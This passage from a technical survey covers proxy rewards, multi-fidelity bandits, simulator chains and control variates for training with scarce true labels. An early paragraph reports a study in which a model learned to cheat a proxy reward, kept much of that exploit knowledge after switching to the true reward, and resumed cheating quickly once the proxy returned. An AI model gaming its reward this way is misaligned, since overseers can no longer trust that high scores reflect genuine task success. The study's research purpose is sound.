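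Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2022), in *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, prove a general version of this for a choice between two actions. After $n$ updates with rewards of 1 and 0, they swap the rewards and count the updates needed to return to the starting policy. Policy gradient always needs more than $n$. A different rule, which trains the policy to predict the currently best action, needs at most $2 + \frac{1}{\eta}\log(1 + 2\eta n)$ with learning rate $\eta$. For $n = 1000$ and $\eta = 0.1$, this bound is about 55 updates. But using this rule requires knowing which action is best, and they classify it as unsuitable for updates from random samples. They also show that policy gradient unlearns even more slowly when the learning rate falls. This matters because trainers often reduce the learning rate over the same period as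 the proxy's weight.

Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, find that leaving a bad, nearly deterministic policy can take exponentially long. Actions even worse than the currently most likely one reinforce it, and can at first make the best action less likely. Their remedy scales each gradient term according to how much better than average the action was and how improbable it was. In the limiting version they analyse for simple choice problems, escape time grows only logarithmically with the initial probability ratio.

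*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) gives direct evidence that a late switch to the true reward can suppress cheating while leaving much of what the model learned about cheating in place. The model was first trained on a proxy that it could cheat in three ways. Switching to the true reward cut the cheating rate to 0.03. When the experimenters restored the proxy after 80 steps of true reward, the rate rose to 0.25 within 22 steps, whereas the untrained model had taken 164 steps to reach that rate. The switch also hardly changed how readily the model reasoned about exploits when asked directly. That measure ended at 0.71 after the switch and at 0.78 in a run that kept the proxy throughout.

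### Learning the weight from the true reward

A schedule fixes the weight in advance, however the training goes. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, adjust it during training according to the true reward that results. Their method, BiPaRS, uses a network $z_\phi$ that outputs a separate weight for every combination of state and action:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) + z_\phi(s,a)\,p(s,a)$$

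The network's parameters $\phi$ solve a *two-level* problem:

$$\max_\phi\; J_r\big(\pi_{\theta^*(\phi)}\big) \quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*(\phi) = \arg\max_\theta\, J_{\tilde r}(\pi_\theta)$$

The lower level trains the policy to maximise the weighted sum, and the upper level adjusts the weights so that the resulting policy earns more true reward. In practice, training alternates between the two levels.

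The difficulty lies in working out how a change of weight would alter the policy. Hu and colleagues use three approximations. One feeds the weights into the policy as an additional input, so that their influence is easy to compute. Another looks only at the latest policy update. For one-step episodes, it gives the effect of the weight on a sampled answer $y_i$ as

$$\frac{\partial J_r}{\partial z(y_i)} \approx \eta\; p(y_i)\; g_r \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i)$$

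where $g_r$ is the gradient of the true return after the update. If the proxy reward is positive, the weight rises when making $y_i$ more probable would also increase true reward, and falls when it would reduce it. The remaining approximation carries this calculation through all earlier updates.

The first test of BiPaRS used a simulated cart that has to balance a pole for up to 200 steps. The true reward was −1 when the pole fell and zero otherwise, and the proxy gave 0.1 for pushing in the right direction. When the agent chose only between left and right, PPO, a widely used policy gradient algorithm, balanced the pole for about 170 steps on the true reward alone. With the proxy it came close to 200, whether BiPaRS set the weights or the experimenters just added the two rewards.

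The difference appeared when they reversed the proxy so that it punished correct pushes. Simple addition did badly throughout. In the version with continuous forces, two variants of BiPaRS reached about 180 steps and the other reached 130. Their weights had turned negative, which converted the punishment into a reward. BiPaRS also did better than simple addition when the proxy was random numbers. In five harder tasks with simulated robots, the proxy discouraged the use of force. In the hopping robot task, two of the variants first reduced the force, then increased it, and ended far ahead of the other methods.

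Separate weights are worthwhile only if the proxy's quality varies. A single learned weight was faster than the full network when the proxy was helpful everywhere or harmful everywhere, but the network did better when the proxy was right for a pole leaning one way and wrong for a pole leaning the other. The quality of the assistant's judge also varies, because its scores help tell D from B but are misleading for C. A separate weight could turn negative for C alone, but the upper level would first need true labels for C, which arrive about once in 10,000 answers.

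BiPaRS has no proof that it reaches a good policy. Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, have since proved that a related algorithm converges in problems with finitely many states and actions, and they list reward shaping among its applications. The algorithm converges to a point where small changes to the reward parameters no longer help, which may not be the best one. The bound on the number of samples grows as $\epsilon^{-10}$, where $\epsilon$ is the error tolerated in the squared gradient, so halving the error multiplies the bound by about a thousand. The bound grows only as $\epsilon^{-3}$ if the trainer accepts a permanent bonus for randomness in the policy.

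### HEPO: a second policy as the standard

Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, call the proxy a heuristic and start from a practical observation. In robotics, a policy that trains only on a well-designed heuristic often earns more true reward than one that trains on the true reward itself. Their method, HEPO, trains such a heuristic policy $\pi_p$ alongside the main policy $\pi$ and requires the main policy to do at least as well:

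$$\max_\pi\; J_r(\pi) + J_p(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_r(\pi) \ge J_r(\pi_p)$$

A *Lagrange multiplier* $\alpha \ge 0$, a price for violating the condition, turns this into ordinary training. The main policy learns from the reward $(1+\alpha)\,r + p$, and after each batch the multiplier changes with step size $\eta$:

$$\alpha \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \alpha - \eta\,[\,J_r(\pi) - J_r(\pi_p)\,]\big)$$

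HEPO raises $\alpha$, and with it the relative weight of the true reward, when the main policy falls behind the heuristic policy on true reward, and lowers it when the main policy is ahead. This is equivalent to a weighted sum with proxy weight $w = 1/(1+\alpha)$, so the proxy never gets more weight than the true reward. Each policy generates half of the episodes and both learn from all of them, with a correction for data from the other policy, so HEPO needs no more simulation than training one policy.

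Lee and colleagues tested HEPO on nine simulated robotics tasks and 20 tasks for a pair of robot hands, with five runs each. The true reward was distance, speed, or whether the robot reached its goal, and the heuristics were carefully engineered and came with the tasks. HEPO had a 62% chance of beating the heuristic-only policy, with a confidence interval entirely above 50%. Training on the plain sum of the two rewards, with one weight for all tasks, did slightly worse than training on the heuristic alone. Training on the true reward alone generally did worse than both.

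The gain was larger with poorer heuristics. Twelve graduate students each wrote a heuristic reward for a robot arm that opens a cabinet. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the original heuristic 1, training on the students' heuristics alone scored 0.44 and HEPO scored 0.94, averaged over the middle half of the runs. HEPO was clearly better for nine of the twelve heuristics. Two students had got a sign wrong and rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet. These results cover a single task, and only HEPO had access to the true reward. The published comparison doesn't include a plain weighted sum with the students' heuristics, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the constraint.

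Potential-based shaping did no better than the true reward alone on the 29 tasks and scored 0.00 with the students' heuristics. Lee and colleagues conclude that the guarantee rarely holds in practice, but the experiment doesn't show this. The theorem guarantees that shaping won't change which policy is best, not that a learner will find that policy quickly. They also used the heuristic reward itself as the potential, and an immediate reward can be a poor guide to how much reward a learner can get later from a state.

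The better the heuristic policy does on the true reward, the stricter the constraint. In the assistant example, a policy trained on the judge alone ends up always answering C, which earns a true reward of 0.10. Every possible policy earns at least that much, so all of them meet the constraint. If missing labels count as zero, the main policy will also end up always answering C, and $\alpha$ will never rise. If the trainer divides labels by the sampling rate, the sum already favours B, so the constraint adds nothing. An earlier method, EIPO, uses a policy trained on the true reward as the standard, which would be stricter here. Lee and colleagues found that this standard worked worse on their robots, because the policy learned so little from the true reward alone.

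### Which guarantees hold

Bahrpeyma sorts methods that change the reward during training by the strongest property anyone has established for them.

| Class | What is established | Example |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | The best policies stay exactly the same | Potential-based shaping with matching weights |
| G2 | The learner reaches the exact solution in the limit | Behboudian and colleagues' fading advice |
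| G3 | Another formal result, such as a bound | HuRL, which blends in an estimate of future reward on a schedule |
| G4 | No such theorem, but measured performance guides the changes | BiPaRS |
| G5 | Experiments only | Bonuses for visiting unfamiliar states |

Bahrpeyma doesn't classify HEPO, but it would fit G4, since Lee and colleagues state that it isn't guaranteed to reach the best policy. None of the methods he classifies both chooses its extra reward by measured performance and leaves the best policies exactly unchanged. His selection is not exhaustive, and he sees no reason why these two properties should be incompatible. For instance, a method could learn the weights $w_k$ in the faded potential from the true reward.

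A G1 guarantee can also fail in the program that a trainer runs. Many algorithms store and reuse past experience. If the program updates the potential of a stored step's later state but not its earlier one, the terms no longer cancel. Bahrpeyma also points out that rescaling the combined reward during training can change the balance between its parts, so the effective $w$ may differ from the one the trainer chose.

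### How much true reward the methods need

None of these methods was designed to save true labels. Potential-based shaping does not itself reduce the number needed, though faster learning may reduce the total. BiPaRS uses the true reward at both levels throughout training, which meant 1.2 million steps in the pole-balancing task. HEPO computes the true reward for every episode of both policies. A simulator can supply these rewards automatically, but an expert would have to judge each episode by hand.

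HEPO could use fewer labels to update $\alpha$, because the update requires only the difference between two averages. With the assistant's standard deviation of 0.29, about 67 random labels for each policy would make a difference of 0.1 twice as large as its standard error. But the main policy also trains on $(1+\alpha)\,r$ for each answer, where missing labels cause the same noise as in a plain weighted sum.

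## Choosing between cheap and accurate simulators

When each true score requires money or machine time, the learner can choose which source to use before each trial. Engineers call a source's accuracy its *fidelity*, and they often have several sources, such as a formula that takes microseconds, a simulation that takes hours, and the real machine. Someone training a model can choose between an AI judge and a panel of experts in the same way.

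The simplest version of the problem is a *multi-armed bandit*, named after slot machines. The learner has $K$ options, or *arms*, and each trial of an arm returns a noisy score. In a *multi-fidelity* bandit, the learner picks an arm and also a source. With two sources, a cheap trial of arm $k$ costs $\lambda_1$ and returns $p_k$ on average, while an accurate trial costs $\lambda_2$ and returns $r_k$ on average. The learner doesn't know these averages, but it does know a number $\zeta$ (zeta) such that

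$$|p_k - r_k| \le \zeta \quad\text{for every arm } k$$

The bias of the cheap source is at most $\zeta$ in either direction on every arm. More cheap trials improve the estimate of $p_k$, but even a perfect estimate leaves $r_k$ uncertain by $\zeta$ either way.

### MF-UCB

Kandasamy, Dasarathy and colleagues (2016), in *The Multi-fidelity Multi-armed Bandit*, introduced this model and an algorithm for it, MF-UCB. One of their examples is an advertiser who wants to know how an ad performs over an hour and can get a biased hint by showing it for a shorter time. The algorithm repeats three steps:

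1. For each arm and source, it computes an upper bound on the arm's true reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the source has returned $s$ scores for the arm, the bound is their average plus $\sqrt{\rho \log t / 2s}$ for noise, plus $\zeta$ if the source is the cheap one. Here $t$ counts all trials so far and $\rho$ is a constant that sets the level of caution. Each arm keeps the lower of its two bounds.
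2. It picks the arm with the highest bound.
3. It tries that arm cheaply if the noise term of the cheap source is still at least $\gamma = \zeta\sqrt{\lambda_1/\lambda_2}$. Otherwise it pays for an accurate trial.

Cheap trials alone can push a poor arm's bound below the reward of the best arm, and the algorithm then almost never picks the poor arm again. The remaining arms reach the threshold $\gamma$ and go on to accurate trials. With this threshold, the algorithm uses about as much of its budget on cheap trials of an arm as it would need to estimate the arm's reward to within $\zeta$ by accurate trials.

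Kandasamy and colleagues measure success by *regret*, the reward lost compared with always choosing the best arm. Apart from any unspent remainder of the budget $\Lambda$, it is

$$R(\Lambda) = \Lambda\, r_\star - \sum_t \lambda_{m_t}\, r_{k_t}$$

where $r_\star$ is the true reward of the best arm, and $k_t$ and $m_t$ are the arm and source of trial $t$. Each trial counts with the arm's true reward, whichever source the learner used, multiplied by the cost of the trial. This suits advertising, where the cost is display time and an ad earns clicks for as long as it is on show.

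Let $\Delta_k = r_\star - r_k$ be the true gap between arm $k$ and the best arm, and let $g_k = r_\star - p_k - \zeta$ be the part of that gap that cheap trials can establish. For large budgets, and up to constant factors,

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[R(\Lambda)]}{\log(\Lambda/\lambda_2)} \;\lesssim\; \sum_{k:\, g_k > 2\gamma} \Delta_k\,\frac{\lambda_1}{g_k^2} \;+\; \sum_{\text{other } k} \frac{\lambda_2}{\Delta_k}$$

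where the second sum leaves out the best arm. Regret thus grows only with the logarithm of the budget, and arms that cheap trials can rule out add to it at the cheap price. A standard algorithm that uses only the accurate source pays $\lambda_2/\Delta_k$ for every arm. Kandasamy and colleagues also prove that no reasonable strategy can do better by more than a constant factor, except on arms that the cheap source can only just rule out. The cheap source saves little on arms that are nearly as good as the best one. In simulations of four artificial problems, MF-UCB had less regret than the standard algorithm every time.

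### One large error

In the assistant example, the four kinds of answer can serve as arms, with the AI judge as the cheap source and the experts as the accurate one. The judge's largest error is 0.85, but it would be 0.1 without C (long answers with invented sources). The table adds each of these values of $\zeta$ to the judge's scores.

| Answer | Judge's score | Upper bound without C ($\zeta = 0.1$) | Upper bound with C ($\zeta = 0.85$) |
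|---|---|---|---|
| A: short, correct | 0.70 | 0.80 | 1.55 |
| B: long, correct | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.75 |
| C: long, with invented sources | 0.95 | – | 1.80 |
| D: short, wrong | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1.05 |

The best true reward is 0.80. Without C, the learner can tell from the judge's scores that D earns at most 0.30, so it can discard D without asking an expert. Ruling out D takes about twice as many scores from the judge as it would from the experts, because $g_k$ is 0.50 and $\Delta_k$ is 0.70. If a judge's score costs a cent and an expert's costs a dollar, using the judge is still about fifty times cheaper.

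With C, the judge can't rule out any answer, because elimination requires a score below −0.05 and the judge gives none that low. $\zeta$ doesn't account for how rare C is, at one answer in 100, or for the judge's error on D being only 0.10. The average bias of 0.03 made this judge look better than it was, but under the worst-case bound a single error makes it useless for elimination. A separate bound for each kind of answer would let the learner discard D again, but the trainer would need true labels or other evidence to know where the judge is reliable.

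Elimination needs only half of the bound, the limit on how much the judge underrates an answer. Suppose the trainer doesn't know about C and sets $\zeta$ to 0.1. C then has the highest upper bound, so MF-UCB picks it, soon requests expert labels, and finds that it earns 0.10. Overrating therefore uses some expert labels but does no lasting damage. Underrating is more dangerous, because if the judge scored the best answer more than $\zeta$ too low, the learner might discard it and never find out. This judge underrates only A, by 0.10, so a bound on underrating alone would be 0.10 even with C included.

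This escape works because a bandit learner can ask for a trial of C. A random sample of one answer in 100 would rarely include C. If experts instead checked the ten highest-scoring answers in a batch of 1,000, almost all of them would be C.

### What counts as a loss

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Fidelity Multi-Armed Bandits Revisited*, changed the definition of regret. They consider a company that can pay for a large user study before it distributes an ad. The study provides better information, but it doesn't make the ad earn more. They therefore stop multiplying the reward by the cost:

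$$R(\Lambda) = \frac{\Lambda}{\lambda_1}\, r_\star - \sum_t r_{k_t}$$

The ideal is now to choose the best arm at the lowest price every time, and each accurate trial spends money that could have paid for several cheap ones. For any fixed problem, regret can still grow as slowly as $\log \Lambda$. But no algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of $K^{1/3}\Lambda^{2/3}$ on every problem. Wang and colleagues give an algorithm that matches this limit up to logarithmic factors. It tests arms only with the most accurate source, then uses the arms it has not ruled out at the lowest price.

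Neither definition fits training in a simulator very well, because simulated success earns nothing. Kandasamy and colleagues give the example of a gold-mining robot, whose simulations produce no gold. A better goal for training is to find the best arm with a given confidence at the lowest total cost. Wang and colleagues studied this goal too, but in *Optimal Multi-Fidelity Best-Arm Identification*, Poiani, Degenne and colleagues (2024) found a mistake in Wang and colleagues' proofs and showed in experiments that the algorithms may never stop. Poiani and colleagues also proved a tighter lower bound on the cost, and their algorithm, MF-GRAD, reaches it as the permitted chance of error goes to zero.

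In one of Poiani and colleagues' test problems, four arms have a true reward of 0.5 and one has 0.6. The cheap source scores every arm 0.1 too low, $\zeta$ is 0.1, and an accurate trial costs ten times as much as a cheap one. The cheapest strategy tests the four poor arms only with the cheap source and the best arm only with the accurate one, spending 62% of the budget on the best arm. The cheap scores show that each poor arm earns at most $0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5$. But they show only that the best arm earns at least $0.5 - 0.1 = 0.4$, which doesn't prove that it beats the others. Poiani and colleagues also show that in almost all problems with two arms, each arm has a single fidelity at which the learner should test it.

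### A chain of simulators

*Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Fidelity Simulators* (Cutler, Walsh and How, 2014) presents a method for robots that must learn to make a series of decisions. It arranges simulators in a chain, from the cheapest up to the real robot. At each level, the learner builds a model of the rewards and the effects of actions, and records which actions it has tried often enough in each state to know their results. It assigns high values to the others so that it will explore them.

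The learner passes its value estimates up the chain. $Q_i(s,a)$ is the return it expects at level $i$ if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts as well as possible afterwards. At the next level, these estimates cap the value of anything still unknown, so the learner avoids expensive trials of actions that already failed in simulation. The learner also passes what it knows about rewards and the effects of actions down the chain. If the real car spins out on tight turns, the learner copies this into its model of the simulator and looks there for a better plan.

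The levels must satisfy

$$Q^*_{i+1}(s,a) \le Q^*_i(s,a) + \beta_i$$

where $Q^*_i$ is the exact value at level $i$ and $\beta_i$ is a known tolerance. This is a one-sided bound of the kind that suffices for elimination. A cheap simulator may overrate an action by any amount but may underrate it by no more than $\beta_i$. Cutler and colleagues consider this common in practice, since simple simulators tend to assume that every manoeuvre works perfectly. A simulator that exaggerated a danger would violate the assumption, and the learner could miss the best policy.

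The learner moves up a level after a set number of consecutive steps involving only states and actions it knows, which suggests that its policy has settled. It moves down when it has learned something new at the current level and is about to take an action it doesn't yet know at the level below. In the experiments, it waited for several such actions before moving down. For the bandit version, Cutler and colleagues prove that, with high probability, any action the learner tries in the real world is either close to the best or one that could be ruled out only in the real world.

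A test with five actions shows the benefit of moving back down:

| Level | Rewards of the five actions |
|---|---|
| Cheapest simulator | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.1 |
| Middle simulator | 0.8, 0.8, 0.6, 0.6, 0.1 |
| Target task | 0.4, 0.4, 0.6, 0.6, 0.1 |

The two actions that look best in the middle simulator are actually mediocre. A learner without simulators needed 100 trials on the target task, and one that could move up a level but not back down needed 80. The full method needed 60, because it went back and spent 20 more trials in the middle simulator.

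Cutler and colleagues then used a small remote-controlled car that had to lap a track as fast as possible. The simplest simulator assumed that the car followed its commands exactly, and the second one modelled wheel slip. In the first task, the learner chose one turning radius and two speeds for a three-lap run, which gave 125 combinations. Without simulators it would have needed at least 250 real runs, since each combination required two. The method that only moves up needed no more than 60, and the full method needed fewer than half that number. In the second task, the car chose a radius and speed for each segment of the track, and the full method used 35% fewer real samples than the method that only moves up. Lap times were about 3.7 seconds with either method. The simplest simulator ruled out policies that were too slow, and the second ruled out those that took curves too fast. The results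 are averages over only three runs per method.

*Real-World Reinforcement Learning via Multifidelity Simulators* (Cutler, Walsh and How, 2015), the journal version, again reports near-optimal driving with fewer real samples than one-way transfer or learning without simulators. Cutler's doctoral thesis from the same year, *Reinforcement learning for robots through efficient simulator sampling*, adds an approach for continuous movements that uses simulator data as prior information and updates it with real data. Cutler tested this approach on an inverted pendulum and a drifting car.

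### Switching on uncertainty

Counting trials is a crude way to measure what the learner knows, because a trial in one state can also teach it about similar states. A later version of Cutler's method uses Gaussian processes, statistical models that give a prediction and a variance for every point. *Adaptive Learning of Design Strategies over Non-Hierarchical Multi-Fidelity Models via Policy Alignment* (Agrawal and McComb, 2024) describes the learner as changing level according to the variance at the current point and the summed variance of its past experience.

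*Multi-Fidelity Hybrid Reinforcement Learning via Information Gain Maximization* (2025) also accounts for how much compute each simulator uses. It trains several policies at once on different resamplings of a recorded dataset, together with data from simulators. Before each round, it estimates how much new data from each simulator would reveal about which policy is best, divides this by the compute that simulator uses, and chooses the simulator with the highest ratio. If no simulator meets a set condition, it uses the most accurate one.

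This kind of uncertainty indicates missing data better than it indicates bias. Policies trained on the same faulty scores can agree on a mistake, and a Gaussian process can have low variance around a wrong value. A bound such as $\zeta$ or $\beta$ accounts for bias, but someone has to supply it.

*Beyond Static Bias* (Lu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) keeps such a bound but lets it shrink as the cheap source is used, as it might for an AI judge that improves through calibration. For each arm, it replaces $\zeta$ with a known function $B_k(n)$ of the number of cheap trials $n$. MF-UCB would switch to the accurate source as soon as the noise in the cheap scores is small enough, but the paper's algorithm, TACC, first checks whether a few more cheap trials would lower $B_k$ by a worthwhile amount. These extra trials must together cost no more than one accurate trial.

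Lu and colleagues tested TACC on four ways of prompting a language model to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The cheap source was a weaker model's judgement. The accurate source was a comparison with a reference label, at 500 times the price. Over 200 runs, the average regret was 4,023 for TACC, 5,201 for the same algorithm without the extra trials, 5,359 for MF-UCB and 5,083 for accurate checks alone. The cheap judge therefore did not help MF-UCB, which did worse than accurate checks alone. The conditions were favourable to TACC, because a formula determined how the judge's error shrank and the algorithm was given a valid bound on it. They leave open how to estimate that bound from data.

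### Simulators without a ranking

A chain requires the simulators to be put in order, but two cheap simulators may each be better in different places, as when one model of airflow suits smooth flow and another suits turbulent flow. Agrawal and McComb's method, ALPHA, trains a separate policy for each simulator and, at every step, compares the cheap simulators' policies with the accurate simulator's policy. If the angle between a cheap policy's average action and the accurate policy's is below a threshold, ALPHA usually uses that cheap simulator for the step, and the accurate policy learns from that data too. If no cheap policy is that close, ALPHA usually uses the accurate simulator. The threshold falls from 90 degrees to zero during the first nine tenths of training. ALPHA also makes some choices at random to ensure that every simulator gets used.

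Unlike $\zeta$, this criterion has the advantage of ignoring errors that don't change what the policy does. But agreement between the two policies means little early in training, when the policy for the accurate simulator has learned almost nothing. That policy also trains on data from the cheap simulator wherever the two policies agree, so training could reinforce a shared mistake until the threshold tightens.

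Agrawal and McComb tested ALPHA on an artificial landscape with two peaks, where each less accurate simulator was informative about a different peak. They compared it with a method that used the simulators in a fixed order within each episode. One order found solutions about as good as ALPHA's. The reverse order did much worse, and in the example they show, its search ended at the lower peak. ALPHA took more computing time than either fixed order, but less than training on the accurate simulator alone. ALPHA is therefore most useful when the trainer doesn't know the right order and would have to try several.

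*Multi-fidelity reinforcement learning for time-optimal quadrotor re-planning* (Ryou, Wang and Karaman, 2025) applied multi-fidelity training to real drones. The policy updates a flight path in 2 milliseconds on average, while the baseline, a conventional planner, takes several minutes. This comparison doesn't show how much the mix of fidelities saved.

### Testing a simulator before training

All these methods risk settling on the option that scores highest under the less accurate source. Kandasamy, Dasarathy and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-fidelity Gaussian Process Bandit Optimisation*, extend their approach to continuous ranges of options and show that simpler strategies can get stuck at the less accurate source's optimum. Searching only near that optimum doesn't solve the problem, because the true optimum may be far from it.

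*Fidelity Regret* (2026) proposes measuring this risk before training. It takes the design that scores highest under the cheap simulator and calculates how far it falls short of the best design under the accurate simulator, as a share of the range of accurate scores. For the assistant's judge, the result is 0 without C, because the judge then scores B highest, and 1 with C, the worst possible value. The measure thus detects the problem that a correlation of 0.89 did not reveal. But *Fidelity Regret* computes it by checking every combination in a limited set of designs, which is impossible for all the answers a language model might give. If the trainer's sample happened to contain no C, the measured value would be 0.

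## Using the proxy only to reduce noise: control variates

When a learner switches between simulators, the less accurate one still affects which option it settles on. Using the proxy as a control variate is a more cautious approach, because the learner estimates only the true reward and uses the proxy to check whether its few true labels come from an unusually good or bad sample.

Suppose experts check ten of the assistant's answers. By chance, four are type D (short and wrong) instead of the usual two, and the other six are split evenly between types A and B. Their average true reward is 0.52, below the policy's real average of 0.65. The AI judge scored the same ten answers, and their average proxy reward is 0.56, compared with 0.68 over all the assistant's answers. By the proxy, the sample is about 0.12 worse than usual, and adding roughly that amount to the average true reward gives 0.64.

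In general, let $X_{\text{high}}$ be the accurate quantity that the learner wants to average, $X_{\text{low}}$ the cheap version of it for the same answer or episode, and $\mu_{\text{low}}$ the mean of the cheap version, which the learner estimates from many cheap scores. The learner then averages

$$Z = X_{\text{high}} + c\,(X_{\text{low}} - \mu_{\text{low}})$$

The bracket has a mean of zero, so $Z$ has the same mean as $X_{\text{high}}$ for any fixed number $c$. The proxy's bias drops out because it affects $X_{\text{low}}$ and $\mu_{\text{low}}$ equally. The coefficient does change the variance:

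$$\text{Var}(Z) = \text{Var}(X_{\text{high}}) + 2c\,\text{Cov}(X_{\text{high}}, X_{\text{low}}) + c^2\,\text{Var}(X_{\text{low}})$$

This is a quadratic in $c$. It is smallest when $c$ is minus the covariance divided by the variance of $X_{\text{low}}$. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two quantities, and $\sigma_{\text{high}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{low}}$ are their standard deviations, this best coefficient is

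$$c^* = -\rho\,\frac{\sigma_{\text{high}}}{\sigma_{\text{low}}}$$

With it, the variance of $Z$ is $1-\rho^2$ times the variance of $X_{\text{high}}$.

For the assistant, $c^*$ is −0.99 and $\rho$ is 0.89, so the variance falls to a fifth of its original value. With unlimited proxy scores, 100 true labels give about as precise an estimate of a fixed policy's average reward as 500 would without the proxy. In a batch of 1,000 answers with ten true labels, the standard error falls from 0.09 to 0.04.

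*Gradient Prediction with Control Variates in the Cheap-Forward Regime* (2025) uses the same formula with approximations of a network's gradients that take little compute. It points out that the errors cancel because both batches come from the same distribution. If experts checked only the ten answers the judge scored highest, as a bandit algorithm might have them do, the bracketed term would no longer average to zero. The best coefficient moves towards zero when the separate batch used to estimate $\mu_{\text{low}}$ is small, because that estimate is then noisy too. Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that trainers can use to correct AI preference labels, relies on the same cancellation.

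### Which noise a proxy can remove

A proxy can correct for an unlucky choice of answers to label, but not for experts disagreeing about the same answer. If expert scores scattered around the true reward with a standard deviation of 0.2, the correlation in the example would drop to 0.73, and 100 labels with the proxy would give an estimate as precise as about 215 labels without it, instead of 500.

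*Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (Hemo, Sefi and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for robots. The method trains a *critic*, a network that predicts future reward, on real data. For every recorded step, it resets a simulator to the same state and repeats the action. With real data alone, noise in the critic's gradient comes both from which states and actions the data happen to contain and from what happened to follow each action. The simulator draws its outcomes independently of the real ones, so it can reduce only the noise from which states and actions the data contain.

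Hemo and colleagues compare the control variate with two older approaches. Mixing simulated steps into the training data biases the critic's targets, however little weight the simulated steps get. *Importance sampling* removes the bias by weighting each simulated step by how much more likely it is in reality than in the simulator, but the weights can become very large. If both environments are deterministic and produce different next states, the weights are zero or infinite. The control variate still needs a weight for how often each state and action occurs in reality compared with the simulator, and the proof assumes that the learner knows this weight. In simulated robot tasks, the control variate matched or outperformed mixing.

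A single coefficient for all answers also has a cost where the proxy is badly wrong, as it is for C (long answers with invented sources). When experts check a share $q$ of a batch, the control variate amounts to giving each answer the reward

$$R = 0.99\,p + \frac{z}{q}\,(r - 0.99\,p)$$

where $z$ is 1 for a checked answer and 0 otherwise. The expected value of $R$ is $r$, whereas the weighted sum had an expected value of $r + w\,p$. But with average rewards subtracted and one answer in 100 checked, an answer of type C gets +0.27 if nobody checks it and −82 if somebody does. With true labels alone, these figures would be 0 and −55. The judge's scores therefore cut the variance of the overall average by four fifths while more than doubling the variance of C's reward. Most batches from the starting policy contain no checked C, and their updates make C more common.

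### Scoring one episode both ways

The method needs pairs of accurate and proxy values that are correlated. If the two sources differ only in their reward, pairs are easy to obtain because the learner can score the same episode with both rewards. For example, an expert and an AI judge can score the same answer from a language model.

*Multifidelity Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (Khairy and Balaprakash, 2022) applies this idea to problems small enough to store a separate value estimate for every state and action. The learner runs an episode in the accurate environment, records its return, and calculates what the same states and actions would have earned under the proxy reward. It estimates the mean proxy return from many additional episodes that use only the proxy. The paper proves that this method multiplies the number of accurate episodes sufficient for a given precision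 by $1-\rho^2$. Better estimates also raise a lower bound on the probability that the learner identifies the best action. Unlike Cutler and colleagues' chain of simulators, the method doesn't require a known limit on the simulator's error.

One experiment involved searching for good neural network designs. The true reward was a network's accuracy after 200 passes through the training data, and the proxy was its accuracy after ten. A full training run includes the tenth pass, so it supplies both scores. The control variate led to better designs than the true reward alone for the same number of full evaluations. The gain was smaller when the proxy environment also covered fewer designs. In artificial problems with 200 states, more proxy episodes improved the policy, but a very noisy proxy environment gave no benefit because its correlation with the accurate one was too weak.

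Scoring an episode with both the true and proxy rewards can still leave the estimate biased if the two environments respond differently to the same action. The recorded episode follows the accurate environment's dynamics, while the additional episodes follow the simulator's. Their average proxy returns can therefore differ even with unlimited data, in which case the correction does not average to zero. Khairy and Balaprakash describe their estimator as unbiased without limiting this claim to environments that respond the same way.

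### Multi-fidelity policy gradients

Liu, Neary and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Fidelity Control Variate Approach for Policy Gradient Estimation*, extended control variates to neural network policies and to simulators that respond differently from the target environment. Their method, MFPG, builds on REINFORCE. For an episode of $T$ steps, they define

$$X = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} G_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

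where $G_t$ is the discounted reward from step $t$ onwards. The gradient of $X$ is the episode's contribution to the policy gradient. MFPG computes $X$ in both environments, combines the values into $Z$, and updates the policy with the gradient of $Z$.

To get correlated values, MFPG runs a separate episode in the simulator but makes it as similar as possible to the accurate one:

1. It draws a sequence of random numbers, one per step.
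2. It runs the policy in the accurate environment, using these numbers to pick the actions. For a continuous action, the policy outputs a mean and a standard deviation, and the random number determines how far the action lies from the mean.
3. It resets the simulator to the same starting state and runs the policy again with the same random numbers.
4. It runs many more simulated episodes with fresh random numbers to estimate $\mu_{\text{low}}$.

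The actions can still differ, because the two environments may reach different states. If the simulator were perfect and deterministic, the paired episodes would be identical and cancel out. The whole gradient would then come from the large simulated batch.

The convergence theorem bounds the smallest gradient that the learner reaches within $N$ updates:

$$\min_{k \le N} \mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla J(\theta_k)\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{J^\star - J(\theta_1) + (1-\rho^2)\,\frac{\sigma^2 L}{2}\sum_k \alpha_k^2}{\sum_k \big(\alpha_k - \frac{L}{2}\alpha_k^2\big)}$$

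Here $J$ is the true return, $J^\star$ is its best possible value, $\alpha_k$ is the size of update $k$, $\sigma^2$ bounds the noise in the accurate gradient, and $L$ bounds how fast the gradient can change. Setting $\rho$ to zero gives the bound for training on accurate data alone. A better proxy shrinks only the noise term, so the initial gap between the policy's return and the best possible return, $J^\star - J(\theta_1)$, stays the same. With suitably decreasing updates, the gradient of the true return goes to zero however biased the simulator is, although the resulting policy may be only locally optimal.

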